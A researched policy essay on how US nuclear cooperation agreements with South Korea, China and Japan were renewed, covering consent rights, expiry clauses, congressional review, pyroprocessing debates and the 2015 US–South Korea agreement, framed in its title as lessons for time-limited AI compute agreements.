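# How the United States renewed its nuclear agreements with South Korea, China and Japan, and what this implies for time-limited AI compute agreements

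## How US nuclear cooperation agreements begin, run and end

A 123 agreement, named after Section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954, sets the terms of civilian nuclear trade between the United States and another country. Without one in force, American companies may not export reactors, critical reactor parts or reactor fuel to that country. *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin 2026), a primer for the US Congress, lists 26 agreements, including one with the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) and one with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programs around the world. Negotiators set the length of each agreement. Most run for 30 years, but fixed terms with individual countries range from 15 years for Turkey to 50 for Indonesia. The agreement with Taiwan has no end date.

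Three of these agreements, all with East Asian countries that have large nuclear industries, reached the end of their terms between 2014 and 2018. *U.S.-Republic of Korea Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (Nikitin and Holt, 2015) reports that the United States and South Korea extended their 1974 agreement by two years in March 2014 and signed a replacement in June 2015. China and the United States also replaced their 1985 agreement in 2015, with a new 30-year one. Japan's agreement passed its thirtieth anniversary in July 2018 and continued without a new text. Much of the difference comes from a few lines at the end of each agreement, which negotiators had settled decades earlier. Anyone drafting an agreement that gives a foreign country access to American AI chips for a limited time has to choose between similar provisions.

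### What an agreement permits

A 123 agreement allows nuclear trade but does not require it. Each export still needs its own license from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The commission must first find, among other things, that IAEA safeguards will apply to the item, that the recipient will guard it adequately, and that the recipient will not pass it on or reprocess it without American approval. Safeguards are the accounting and inspections the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use.

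Exports can begin years after an agreement is approved. Congress approved the 1985 agreement with China but barred any license under it until the president certified that China would use the items peacefully. Kerr and Nikitin recount that no president did so until Bill Clinton in January 1998. The 30-year agreement therefore supported trade for less than 18 years.

Some nuclear business does not require a 123 agreement. The Commerce Department controls exports of goods that have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. Under a separate procedure, called Part 810 after its place in the federal regulations, the secretary of energy can authorize companies to share reactor designs, operating information, training and fuel-fabrication know-how. The secretary must consider whether an agreement is in force when deciding on a Part 810 request. If an agreement ended, exports of reactors and fuel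 would stop, and transfers of know-how would be harder but still possible.

Most of the conditions in today's agreements date from 1978. India had tested a nuclear explosive four years earlier, and Congress responded by adding nine requirements to the Act, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Congressional Oversight of 123 Agreements* (2015). The requirements are meant to prevent diversion, which is the use of civilian material, equipment or technology for military or other forbidden purposes. A country without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities, including those that don't involve the United States. It must promise not to use American items for any explosive or military purpose, and it must ask permission before enriching, reprocessing or re-exporting them. If it tests a nuclear device or abandons its safeguards agreement, the United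 States may demand the items back. The requirement for safeguards on all activities does not apply to China, because it is one of the five nuclear-weapon states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes.

### Why enrichment and reprocessing get special treatment

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction in most reactors. Enrichment raises that share to a few percent for most reactor fuel, or to about 90 percent for weapons. The same machines, usually centrifuges, can do both, and most of the separation is already done by the time uranium reaches reactor level. If a plant starts with 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 of them uranium-235, and loses none of the 7, it has to remove 825 of the heavier atoms to reach 4 percent, which leaves 175. It then has to remove only about 167 more to reach 90 percent.

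Reprocessing happens after fuel has been used in a reactor. During use, some of the fuel's uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, which makes up roughly 1 percent of typical spent fuel. This plutonium is hard to misuse while it remains in the spent fuel, because the fuel around it is intensely radioactive. A reprocessing plant dissolves the fuel and chemically separates the plutonium and uranium from the waste. The separated plutonium can go into new reactor fuel or into a bomb. South Korean researchers have worked on a variant called pyroprocessing, which uses molten salt and electric current and leaves the plutonium mixed with some other elements.

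An annex to the *Agreement for Cooperation Between the Government of the United States of America*, which the United States and Japan signed in 1987, sets three levels of guarding for nuclear material. The levels suggest how the two governments ranked the dangers. Two kilograms of plutonium outside irradiated fuel require the strictest level, while uranium enriched to less than 10 percent needs only the lightest, whatever the quantity. The Congressional Research Service (2026) describes enrichment and reprocessing plants as the most proliferation-sensitive nuclear facilities.

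The Atomic Energy Act does not require partner countries to give up uranium enrichment and reprocessing. Some experts and members of Congress think it should, and call a binding promise to forgo both the "gold standard." The United Arab Emirates and Taiwan have made that promise. The Arms Control Association wanted American negotiators to seek it in new agreements and in renewals with countries that lack the technology, but conceded that sovereign states are very reluctant to give up future options. If a country refuses, the United States relies on its right to be asked for consent before the country enriches or reprocesses material covered by the agreement.

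### Consent rights and US-obligated material

A consent right is the supplier's right to approve or refuse enrichment, reprocessing or retransfer. It covers US-obligated material, which is nuclear material subject to the conditions of a US agreement because it came from the United States or was made with American material or equipment. The process of obligating material starts with an exchange of letters. Under the agreement with Japan, the supplying government gives notice of a planned shipment, and the receiving government confirms in writing that it will hold the item subject to the agreement. The conditions apply once the item enters the receiving country's territory.

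The obligation then extends beyond the material first transferred. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement Between the United States of America and China* (2015) applies its reprocessing clause to nuclear material that one side transfers to the other, any nuclear material that passes through transferred equipment, and whatever either of these produces. For example, an operator might load 20 tonnes of fuel, 5 of them from an American supplier, into a reactor that the recipient designed and built itself. When the fuel comes out, it contains about 200 kilograms of plutonium. The Agreed Minute, an annex of detailed understandings, applies American rights in proportion to the American share of the fuel, so the United States has a say over a quarter of the plutonium, or about 50 kilograms.

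Now suppose the reactor came from the United States. All 20 tonnes of fuel become US-obligated as soon as they are used in it, even the 15 from, say, Kazakhstan, and so do all 200 kilograms of plutonium. If the operator later turns that plutonium into new fuel, any plutonium the new fuel produces is also US-obligated. One exported reactor can therefore bring decades of other countries' fuel under American conditions. Nobody can tell uranium atoms apart by origin, so the two governments track the obligations in accounts and treat equal quantities of equivalent material as interchangeable.

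The consent right varies in strength among the three agreements. The Japanese and Chinese agreements allow enrichment below 20 percent without further permission, but the South Korean agreement does not. In *Testimony of Assistant Secretary Thomas M. Countryman*, Countryman (2015) told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on behalf of the State Department that the South Korean agreement gives the United States consent rights over any future enrichment or reprocessing of US-obligated material. He said it also establishes a procedure, run by a standing High-Level Bilateral Commission, for studying whether to grant consent.

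The United States can decide on each request as it arrives, or it can give advance consent to a whole category of future activity. Either way, the Act calls the approval a "subsequent arrangement". The secretary of energy must publish a finding that the activity will not harm American security and, if it involves reprocessing, send Congress a report and wait at least 15 days. The first such case came in August 1978, when Japan asked to ship spent fuel to the United Kingdom for reprocessing. Similar requests followed for ten years, until the 1988 agreement gave Japan advance consent for 30 years.

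That step was legally contentious. In February 1988 the General Accounting Office, the audit agency of Congress, concluded that the proposed agreement did not meet the Act's requirements on consent to retransfer and reprocessing (GAO 1988). Congress let the agreement take effect anyway. The objection has some force in bargaining as well as in law. A supplier that decides case by case can grant or withhold consent every year, whereas one that has consented in advance for the length of an agreement has little left to offer until the term ends. The 2015 agreement with China falls somewhere between the two, because its reprocessing consent takes effect only once both governments agree on procedures.

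### How a term can end

An agreement with a fixed term and no clause about what happens afterward expires when the term ends. The agreements with Kazakhstan and Ukraine expire in 2029, and the one with China expires on October 29, 2045. To keep trading after an agreement expires, the United States and its partner need a new one.

The parties can also replace an agreement before it expires. The 2015 agreement with China ended the 1985 one on the day the new agreement entered into force. It also applied to everything already delivered under the old agreement, so no shipment was left uncovered. The 1987 agreement with Japan replaced the 1968 one in the same way.

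An extension keeps the existing text in force for a set period. Some agreements provide for this themselves. Those with Australia, Canada, Switzerland and Euratom renew automatically for five years at a time, and the Euratom agreement's first 30 years ended in April 2026. If an agreement has no such provision, Congress can authorize an extension by law, as it did for South Korea in 2014.

Japan's agreement is of the last type, indefinite continuation: after its first 30 years, it remains in force until one side ends it. The Japan Times reported in July 2018 that the agreement stayed in effect because neither government had sought a review. It added that the agreement's future was now less certain, because either government could end it with six months' notice.

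The table sets the three current agreements side by side.

| Agreement | In force since | Initial term | What follows the term | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | October 29, 2015 | 30 years, to October 2045 | Nothing; further exports need a new agreement | At least one year, to terminate at any time |
| South Korea | November 25, 2015 | 20 years, to November 2035 | One automatic extension of five years, to November 2040 | At least two years before the term ends, to prevent the extension |
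| Japan | July 17, 1988 | 30 years, to July 2018 | Indefinite continuation | Six months, to terminate at the end of the 30 years or at any time afterwards |

Sources disagree about whether South Korea's agreement can renew more than once. Kerr and Nikitin list automatic five-year "renewals", which would make the agreement open-ended. But President Obama (2015), in *Message to the Congress Transmitting a Proposed Agreement for Cooperation*, described one additional period of five years, and Countryman also spoke of a single extension. Their version is safer to rely on because both spoke for the government that had just negotiated the text.

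The length of an agreement's term is a poor guide to how firmly it binds the parties. Either government can leave the 30-year agreement with China at any time by giving a year's notice. Until 2018, a party could end the agreement with Japan only over a serious breach, such as a safeguards violation, or over a nuclear explosion of a kind specified in the text. This protected the Japanese government and its utilities, which were planning expensive plants around the agreement, but either party can now end it by giving notice. Under the South Korean agreement, the two governments must consult on an extension as soon as possible after the seventeenth anniversary, in November 2032. A government that wants to block the automatic five-year extension must say so by November 2033, which leaves about a year for the consultation to influence the decision.

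Besides expiring or ending on notice, cooperation can be terminated for cause. The Atomic Energy Act requires the United States to halt nuclear exports to a non-nuclear-weapon state that tests a nuclear device or materially violates its safeguards agreement, unless the president grants a waiver. The individual agreements add further rights. If Japan broke the main conditions of its agreement, the United States could end cooperation and require the return of what it had supplied, though it would have to consult first, weigh the economic effects and pay fair market value. The agreement with China is weaker. It allows either party to suspend or cease cooperation if the other does not comply, but has no clause on returning what was supplied. A government has to decide to take any of these steps and defend its decision, whereas expiry happens by default, and trade continues only if both governments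 act in time.

### What expiry stops and what continues

When an agreement expires, the authority for new exports under it ends. A power station that needs American fuel, or a new pressure vessel or coolant pump from an American factory, would have to find another supplier. The conditions on everything already delivered stay in place. For countries without nuclear weapons, this is partly because one of the nine requirements American law set in 1978 is that safeguards on transferred items continue indefinitely.

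Article 14(7) of the agreement with China shows how such surviving obligations work. It applies whether the agreement expires, a party terminates it, or cooperation stops for any other reason. Five articles then remain in effect:

- Article 5, under which separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium may be stored only at agreed sites, and nothing may go to a third country without the other side's agreement;
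- Article 6, on reprocessing and enrichment;
- Article 7, on physical protection;
- Article 8, which rules out explosive and military uses;
- Article 9, which places the material under China's safeguards agreement with the IAEA.

The Agreed Minute also remains in force, including its proportional rule for plutonium. These conditions apply as long as any of the material, equipment or components remains in the country or under its control anywhere. They can end earlier only if both governments agree that the material is irrecoverable or no longer usable for any activity relevant to safeguards, or that the equipment has no further nuclear use. A reactor that started up in 2018 and ran for 60 years would still be subject to American conditions in 2078, 33 years after the agreement itself ends.

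Article 13, which lets either government ask the other for an annual report on its inventories of obligated items, is not among the articles that remain in force after the agreement expires. The United States would then keep its rights over the material but could no longer use Article 13 to find out how much there was. The clause also ties its duration to physical items, so on a literal reading, Article 8's restrictions on the use of technology and information would end once the last of the American material, equipment and components was gone, even though the knowledge would remain.

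Some conditions also outlast the agreements with South Korea and Japan. Obama told Congress that the key nonproliferation conditions in the South Korean agreement would continue for as long as any of the items remained under South Korea's control. More provisions survive in Japan's agreement than in China's, including the right to demand items back, the procedure for settling disputes, and Article 11, which requires the two governments to make long-term arrangements for consent and perform them in good faith. If an American government terminated the agreement in the hope of cancelling Japan's advance consent, it could therefore expect a legal argument about whether it had succeeded.

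So an approaching expiry puts future supply at risk but leaves the conditions on past supply roughly unchanged. A replacement agreement, however, can change the rules for old exports. When China and the United States replaced their 1985 agreement in 2015, all the new provisions came to apply to items that had been subject to the old one. Japan's negotiators limited the same concession in 1987. The new agreement's conditions would apply to material and equipment from the 1968 agreement, but if the long-term consent arrangements were ever suspended for those items, they would be subject during the suspension only to those new conditions that the old agreement already contained.

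### When Congress has a say

A new 123 agreement goes to Congress for 90 days of continuous session, which includes nearly every calendar day outside long adjournments. The first 30 days are for consultation with the foreign affairs committees of both chambers and the remaining 60 for formal review. The agreement may then enter into force unless a joint resolution of disapproval has become law. The president can veto such a resolution, so opponents would normally need two-thirds of each chamber. An agreement needs a vote of approval from Congress only if the president has exempted it from one of the Act's requirements.

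An automatic extension requires none of these steps, because it was part of the text that Congress originally reviewed. Japan's agreement continued indefinitely after 2018 without a new submission to Congress, and South Korea's current agreement can continue until 2040 in the same way. South Korea's previous agreement had no automatic extension, so in 2014 the administration needed a special law to extend it by two years. Both chambers passed the law unanimously as a temporary measure to avoid disrupting nuclear trade, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-South Korea Relations* (2015).

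Long and open-ended terms have therefore met resistance in Washington. In 2014, members of Congress who held hearings on nuclear cooperation and on a new agreement with Vietnam treated indefinite duration as a problem in itself, according to the Japan Atomic Energy Agency's briefing on new bilateral cooperation frameworks. The Vietnam agreement renews automatically every five years after its first 30 years, with no stated limit. A year later, the Arms Control Association suggested that Congress consider requiring an affirmative vote for any agreement lasting more than 30 years. Congress did not change the Act, but practice seems to have changed. In Kerr and Nikitin's list, none of the six agreements signed since South Korea's, from Norway's in 2016 to Thailand's in 2025, renews automatically. The hearings may have contributed to this change, but the list does not include reasons for the terms.

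Since December 2025, the International Nuclear Energy Act of 2025 (text in PolicyRisk's *International Nuclear Energy*, 2026) has also required the secretary of state to seek to renew or renegotiate 123 agreements scheduled to expire before December 18, 2035. The duty covers every such agreement where renewal or renegotiation is in the American interest, and any new text must still go to Congress. The initial term of South Korea's agreement ends 24 days before the 2035 cutoff, but the agreement is then due to extend automatically for five years. The Act does not settle whether such an agreement counts as "scheduled to expire" before the cutoff.

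## South Korea's missed deadline and the 2015 agreement

In 2010, American and South Korean negotiators began work on a replacement for their 1974 agreement. By 2013 they still could not agree on whether South Korea would be allowed to enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel, and the 1974 agreement was due to expire in March 2014. Congress extended it by two years. The new agreement they signed in June 2015 left the question open but set out a procedure for the two governments to decide it later.

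### The agreement of the 1970s

The *Agreement for Cooperation* that the two governments signed in November 1972 made the United States a supplier and South Korea its customer. Its appendix listed a single power reactor, a 600-megawatt unit at Kori on the southeast coast, and the US Atomic Energy Commission promised all the enriched uranium the reactor would need. South Korea guaranteed that it would use American material and equipment only for civil purposes. If South Korea broke the rules, the United States could demand the items back.

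In May 1974 an amendment lengthened the term from 30 years to 41, which moved the end date to March 19, 2014. It also weakened the American promise to supply fuel. From then on South Korea could buy enrichment services on the same basis as other customers, if American plants had spare capacity.

The consent clause covered reprocessing and any change in the "form or content" of used fuel that contained American material. South Korea could do either only in facilities acceptable to both governments, and only after the two had jointly determined that safeguards would work there. This gave Washington a veto. Even laboratory research needed American agreement, because cutting open a used fuel rod to see how it has aged changes its form.

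By later standards, though, the clause was weak. Officials signed the amendment three days before India's nuclear test and four years before Congress tightened the law. As worded, the clause covered fuel from the United States but not fuel from elsewhere that South Korea used in an American reactor, and no article kept the consent right in force after the term ended. The United States therefore had its own reasons for wanting a new text. Shortly before the negotiators finished, Kim and Hibbs (2015) explained in *What the New U.S.–South Korea Civil Nuclear Cooperation Agreement Means* that American law required the United States to bring agreements from before 1978 up to the new standard.

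### Why Washington was cautious

President Park Chung-hee started a secret nuclear weapons program in the early 1970s, around the time the United States withdrew one of its two infantry divisions from South Korea. His government arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France, then dropped the purchase in 1976 under heavy American pressure. In 2004 South Korea acknowledged experiments that it had not declared to the IAEA. Its scientists had separated less than a gram of plutonium in 1982, and in 2000 they had used lasers to enrich about 0.2 grams of uranium, some of it to 77 percent. These amounts were too small to make a weapon. The IAEA's board expressed serious concern but did not refer the case to the UN Security Council.

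North Korea was a more immediate worry. In 1992 the two Koreas declared that neither would possess enrichment or reprocessing facilities, but the North later built both. According to Nikitin and Holt, American officials feared that approving such facilities in the South would make it harder to get rid of those in the North.

It is unclear how much South Korea's past counted in the talks. Obama and Countryman both praised the country's nonproliferation record when they presented the agreement to Congress, and neither mentioned the weapons program or the undeclared experiments. Kim and Hibbs wrote that Washington did not expect Seoul to build weapons, but did expect other countries, including some whose own agreements were about to end, to ask for whatever South Korea received. South Korea could do little about this objection, because better inspections and a longer clean record might reduce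 distrust but would not stop another government from citing South Korea as a precedent.

### What Seoul wanted

South Korea's negotiators had three aims: more ways to deal with spent fuel, a secure supply of new fuel, and easier reactor exports. Their chief, Park Ro-byug, described the talks in a May 2015 lecture to industry executives, published as *New Korea–US Nuclear Cooperation* (2015). He recalled that the Americans had hoped to keep the matter simple by using their standard text. His side told them there was no easy route because expectations in South Korea were too high.

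Spent fuel was the most pressing of the three. South Korea had 23 reactors in operation, and their operators were running short of storage space. The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI), the state laboratory developing pyroprocessing, saw it as a way to shrink the final repository. KAERI argued that the repository would need as little as a hundredth of the area if fast reactors later burned the plutonium and similar elements. But South Korea had no fast reactors, and no commercial pyroprocessing plant could have opened in time to free space in the storage pools. Steel and concrete casks could hold the fuel for decades at much lower cost.

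South Korea bought all its enriched uranium abroad and wanted at least the option of enriching some itself. The commercial case was weak because the world had more enrichment capacity than it needed. But a country that gets roughly a quarter of its electricity from reactors may still want protection in case a supplier changes its mind, and the 1974 amendment had shown that the United States could scale back a promise to supply fuel.

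The export problem was more practical. In 2009 a South Korean consortium won a contract to build four reactors in the United Arab Emirates, using a design derived from American technology. American companies expected about $2 billion in revenue from the project. Under the old agreement, South Korean exporters needed American consent case by case to send American components on to a third country. In *The New Korea–US Nuclear Agreement and the Tasks of Korean Nuclear Power* (2015), Jun Bong-geun, a professor at South Korea's diplomatic academy who had advised the government on the agreement, described a fear that Washington would delay these permits to help American competitors.

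Japan had held American advance consent to reprocess since 1988. Park listed complaints about unequal treatment, and calls to restore South Korea's "nuclear sovereignty," among the things that had made his job harder. American officials answered that Japan's case was different because it had been reprocessing since 1977 with a plant based on French technology, had no border with North Korea, and had accepted extra controls in return for the consent. The argument that Japan was already reprocessing is awkward for a nonproliferation policy because it rewards the country that built its plant before asking. South Korea had given up its French plant under American pressure.

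### How pyroprocessing works

A tonne of typical spent fuel contains about 940 kilograms of uranium, 10 kilograms of plutonium, 1 or 2 kilograms of other elements heavier than uranium (mainly neptunium, americium and curium), and almost 50 kilograms of fission products, the fragments of split atoms. Pyroprocessing separates these materials with molten salt and electricity instead of the acid and solvents used in an ordinary reprocessing plant.

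Before the three main stages, workers behind thick shielding chop the fuel rods, remove the metal tubes and heat the ceramic pellets until they crumble.

1. *Oxide reduction.* The fuel is a ceramic oxide, and the next stage needs metal. Operators lower it into molten lithium chloride at about 650°C and pass a current through it, which strips away the oxygen. Most of the cesium and strontium, which produce much of the heat in spent fuel, dissolve into the salt. The uranium and plutonium stay together in the metal.
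2. *Electrorefining.* The metal goes into a second salt bath at about 500°C, where a current draws uranium through the salt and onto a steel electrode. Operators then use an electrode of liquid cadmium to collect the plutonium, along with the neptunium, americium and curium, some of the remaining uranium and a few fission products.
3. *Recovery of the metal.* Heating drives off the leftover salt and cadmium. Operators melt what remains and cast it into ingots, which they can turn into fuel for fast reactors.

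The first stage leaves the plutonium diluted in nearly a tonne of other metal. The second concentrates it in a product that weighs a few tens of kilograms at most. This difference determined where the two governments could compromise.

### Does it resist proliferation?

KAERI based its case on the chemistry of the cadmium electrode. Plutonium and the other heavy elements collect there at nearly the same voltage, so the equipment does not yield pure plutonium when run as intended. The americium and curium in the product give off heat and neutrons, which make it awkward to handle and unattractive as weapon material. Operators also have to work by remote control behind shielding, so a thief could not simply carry the product away.

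In pyroprocessing's early years, the United States treated it less strictly, as a variant that did not separate plutonium. According to Kim and Hibbs, the George W. Bush administration later determined that it was a form of reprocessing, because modifications to the technology could readily yield plutonium for weapons. A state that owned the plant could change the operating conditions, or purify the concentrated product by ordinary chemical means in a small shielded laboratory. Purifying the product would be far easier than starting from spent fuel, since most of the bulk and dangerous radiation would already be gone.

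Technical studies gave more support to the critics than to KAERI. Jungmin Kang and Frank von Hippel calculated in *Limited Proliferation-Resistance Benefits from Recycling Unseparated Transuranics and Lanthanides* (2005) that the radiation dose from such mixtures, even with some fission products left in, was far below one sievert an hour at one meter, the usual threshold for treating material as too radioactive to steal. Robert Bari and colleagues from several American national laboratories compared pyroprocessing with conventional reprocessing in *Proliferation Risk Reduction Study of Alternative Spent Fuel Processing* (2009) and found only a modest reduction in proliferation risk, mainly from terrorists and other non-state groups.

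Plutonium was also harder to measure in pyroprocessing. A conventional plant dissolves each batch of fuel in acid, so inspectors can sample a uniform liquid and calculate how much plutonium has entered the plant. In pyroprocessing the fuel passes through as powder, lumps of metal and salt, and one sample may not match the rest. In a plant that handled 100 tonnes of spent fuel a year, containing about a tonne of plutonium, a 1 percent error would amount to 10 kilograms, and the IAEA assumes that 8 kilograms could be enough for a bomb. KAERI's researchers hoped to infer the amount of plutonium from the neutrons that curium emits, but this works only if the ratio of plutonium to curium stays constant through every stage.

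The two sides were partly addressing different risks. KAERI's strongest point was that the mixed product gives some protection against theft, which is true. American officials were asking what a government could do with the plant if it later changed its policy, and the product's chemistry offers little protection against that.

### A ten-year study and a two-year extension

In April 2011 the two governments began a ten-year Joint Fuel Cycle Study of pyroprocessing and other ways to manage spent fuel. Its researchers were to examine whether the technology worked, made economic sense and carried acceptable proliferation risks. In a hearing published as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Reviewing the Civil Nuclear Agreement in South Korea* (2019), Countryman later told senators that the United States took part because South Korea would otherwise have done the research alone, and he thought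 it smarter to have some insight into the work.

Sharing the technology required a separate agreement. The Department of Energy's *Proposed Subsequent Arrangement* (2013) classed most pyroprocessing know-how as sensitive nuclear technology, a legal category for information important to building or running a reprocessing plant. It excluded oxide reduction and the steps before it because they cannot separate plutonium or neighboring heavy elements. South Korea could use the technology it received only for research, and could not process real spent fuel with it unless both governments agreed.

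The technology agreement runs for 20 years, but its main restrictions last as long as either country still holds any of the transferred technology. They also cover versions that one side has modified or combined with its own technology. Each government must report every year on what it holds, even after the agreement ends. The US agreement with China is looser, because its surviving obligations depend on physical items and its reporting clause does not survive. Restrictions on modified know-how may be hard to enforce decades later, because inspectors can count fuel rods, but the annual report on technology depends largely on the honesty of the government that writes it.

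The study would not finish before the agreement expired. By 2013 the negotiators were also running out of time for congressional review. The agreement they eventually signed took effect 162 days after Obama sent it to Congress. At that pace, a replacement for an agreement ending on March 19, 2014 had to reach Congress by early October 2013. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *To Authorize the President to Extend the Term of the Agreement* (September 2013) concluded that too little time remained. It named South Korea's request for advance consent as the most contentious issue.

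The committee warned that a lapse would halt American nuclear exports to South Korea and might harm relations with a key ally. The two governments had agreed to extend the agreement by two years. The bill moved the end date to March 19, 2016 and changed nothing else. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the extension would cost less than $500,000 over five years, mostly for licensing and paperwork.

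The negotiators initialed a text on April 22, 2015, after four and a half years of talks. Foreign Minister Yun Byung-se and Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz signed it on June 15, and it entered into force on November 25, almost four months before the new deadline.

### What the new agreement allowed at once

The new agreement gave South Korea standing approval for several activities that had required case-by-case requests, but these were narrower than the advance consent to pyroprocess or enrich that it had asked for. South Korean laboratories could examine used fuel in existing and future facilities. They could also carry out oxide reduction, but only in existing facilities, which in practice meant KAERI's Advanced Spent Fuel Conditioning Process Facility.

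This last approval was an American concession. According to Nikitin and Holt, the Obama administration had wanted to finish the joint study before approving any such activity. But the United States gave up little, because the Department of Energy had excluded oxide reduction from its definition of sensitive technology two years earlier. The negotiators could therefore permit work up to the point where American officials had judged that the danger began.

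| Activity with US-obligated material | Position from November 2015 |
|---|---|
| Laboratory examination of used fuel | Approved, in existing and future facilities |
| Oxide reduction, the first main stage of pyroprocessing | Approved, in existing facilities |
| Production of medical isotopes from low-enriched uranium | Approved |
| Re-export of fresh low-enriched fuel, equipment and components | Approved for countries that have agreements with both governments |
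| Shipment of spent fuel to Europe for reprocessing | Approved, but return of the plutonium as fuel needs US consent |
| Electrorefining and later stages of pyroprocessing | Only after a further agreement |
| Enrichment below 20 percent | Only after a further agreement |
| Enrichment to 20 percent or more | No route |

The re-export approval was probably the most useful part of the agreement for South Korean companies. It ended the case-by-case permits that had worried reactor exporters, and both governments promised to handle other licenses quickly. The permission to send spent fuel abroad mattered less. South Korea had no plans to use it, and a country that sent its fuel abroad would still eventually have to take back waste or plutonium and find somewhere to put it.

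The United States also agreed to help maintain the supply of low-enriched fuel. Obama described this as a duty to "endeavor" to take necessary and feasible steps, which is weaker than the supply guarantee of 1972. Other changes concerned South Korea's standing in the partnership. It gained consent rights over material it sent to the United States and a right to demand that material back. Moon Joo-hyun, a nuclear engineer at Dongguk University, welcomed the second right in *Tasks Left by the Revised Korea–US Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2015) but said the equality it brought was nominal.

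### The route to a later decision

For everything beyond the first main stage, the negotiators wrote a procedure. It runs through the High-Level Bilateral Commission, which the US deputy secretary of energy and a South Korean vice foreign minister lead. Countryman set out the steps in his written testimony:

1. Officials on the commission study a proposed technique against four tests: whether it works, whether it makes economic sense, whether inspectors can safeguard it, and whether its proliferation risks are acceptable.
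2. If the results are satisfactory, the two governments conclude a further written agreement.
3. The US secretary of energy decides whether advance consent would significantly increase the risk of proliferation, and has the final word.

The joint study was meant to supply the evidence on pyroprocessing. Enrichment had no comparable research program, only the commission's consultations and the 20 percent ceiling.

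*The New U.S.-ROK civil nuclear cooperation agreement*, a Japanese analysis, explains that annexes to the agreement give the procedure its legal form. South Korea may reprocess at facilities listed in one annex and enrich at those listed in another, but both lists were empty when the agreement entered into force. Press accounts sometimes missed this. When Seoul published the text, a Yonhap report carried by Herald K stated that South Korea could reprocess as long as the plutonium stayed mixed with other elements. The two governments might approve such reprocessing later, but they had not yet done so.

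The tests are vague. Countryman gave no threshold for any of them and no date by which the commission had to reach a view. The economic viability condition has a nonproliferation purpose, though it is an odd one for a supplier to impose because the customer would bear the loss. A government that wants a reprocessing plant that makes no commercial sense may want it for another purpose. The condition also favored refusal, because reprocessing cost much more than storage and the world had a surplus of enrichment capacity.

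Delay also had the effect of an American refusal, because as long as the commission reached no conclusion, the annexes stayed empty and South Korea could do no more than it could in 2015. To change anything, Seoul needed a favorable study, a written agreement and an American official willing to sign the finding.

The commission at least gave South Korea somewhere to raise the matter. World Nuclear News' *US and South Korea launch new commission* (2016) reported that the two governments launched it in Washington in early March 2016. At its first full meeting, in South Korea that April, the co-chairs set up working groups on spent fuel management, assured fuel supply, export promotion and export controls, and nuclear security, according to Breaking Energy's *Statement on First Meeting of the United States-Republic of Korea High Level* (2016). The first three matched Seoul's aims in the negotiation,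 and the fourth was closer to American priorities. No earlier US nuclear agreement had created such a commission. Park told his audience that South Korea could now make yearly requests that came close to revising the agreement.

He also warned that a country without technology of its own would get only words from these talks, while one that had it could get problems solved. He urged the industry to invest.

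### A shorter term and a duty to consult

South Korea asked for the agreement to last 20 years, about half as long as the old one. Senator Ben Cardin, the committee's senior Democrat, found this strange, because a country that depends on foreign fuel would normally want a long commitment. Countryman replied that the South Koreans had cited the pace of technological change. The American side did not object, since senators preferred agreements of no more than 30 years. Park also says that his team pressed for the shorter term until the end of the talks because of how fast the country's nuclear industry was developing.

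A short term makes sense for a customer that dislikes part of an agreement and expects to be in a stronger position later. South Korea could also end the agreement on one year's notice, according to the government's summary, printed with Park's lecture. But doing so would put its own fuel and parts at risk and would look hostile to an ally. A scheduled end makes both governments negotiate again without either having to threaten anything.

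The clause on consultation after the seventeenth anniversary, which the old agreement lacked, seems to be a response to what happened in 2013. But that anniversary falls only three years before the initial term ends in November 2035, and the last round took about five years from the opening of talks to entry into force. If the next round began in November 2032 and took as long, a new agreement would take effect around the end of 2037. The automatic five-year extension would cover that delay, so the two governments should not need Congress's help again unless one of them blocks the extension.

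### The Senate hearing

The sharpest criticism came on October 1, 2015, when Countryman appeared before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. Its Republican chairman, Bob Corker, accused the administration of leaving "a bread trail toward reprocessing." He did not dispute that the final decision would come later. But he objected that South Korea would meanwhile invest heavily in pyroprocessing because the agreement seemed to encourage it, and that a later American official would then have to refuse an ally that believed it had been misled.

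Countryman answered that the United States had promised nothing and had made this plain throughout the talks. If President Park Geun-hye thought otherwise, he said, "she has been badly briefed." He conceded that approving the first stage might create expectations among some people. Corker then read out a Korea Herald headline about South Korea gaining more nuclear leeway.

Ed Markey, a Democrat who had fought pyroprocessing in the United States in the 1990s, objected on other grounds. He called the technology an expensive way of burning money, and worried that Japan, China and South Korea might all end up separating plutonium. Countryman denied that the agreement opened the door to pyroprocessing, since the two governments had only postponed the decision. Markey insisted that it did. Countryman agreed that cost and the vulnerability of the material would be central when the governments took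 up the question in 2021. Cardin asked why the United States was considering consent for a country that did not already have the technology, which it had never done before. Countryman replied that South Korea had asked to keep the question open. Cardin still supported the agreement as a fair compromise.

The senators also argued about motive. Corker first accused the administration of putting commerce ahead of security, but by the end he had dropped this charge for South Korea and concluded instead that Seoul wanted what its neighbors had. Countryman said Japan had never been an explicit part of the negotiation, though both teams knew people in Seoul would make the comparison.

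Countryman was right about the law, as the empty annexes show, but Corker had more evidence about expectations than he knew. Five months earlier, Park Ro-byug had told South Korea's nuclear industry that everything would be possible if the country met all the American conditions. Jun wrote in July that the agreement had in effect freed the country's nuclear sector from political and diplomatic restraints. Both men stressed how much work remained, and neither claimed that Washington had already agreed. But they were telling South Koreans to prepare for approval, while Countryman was assuring senators that refusal remained just as likely.

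Congress did not block the agreement. AFP's report on its entry into force, *S. Korea, US ratify new civilian nuclear pact* (2015), stated in its first sentence that the agreement did not give South Korea permission to reprocess spent fuel.

### What the extension cost and gained

Both governments had good reason to avoid a lapse in March 2014. South Korea was building reactors at home and in the Emirates that needed American parts. The Export-Import Bank, which helped finance the Emirates project, estimated that its loan would support about 5,000 jobs in 17 American states. A lapse would also have weakened the United States' legal claim to a say over reprocessing. Unlike a modern agreement, the old one had no clause on surviving obligations, so American officials would have had to argue that their veto over fuel already in South Korea still applied. IAEA safeguards would have continued,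 since they rested on South Korea's own treaty commitments.

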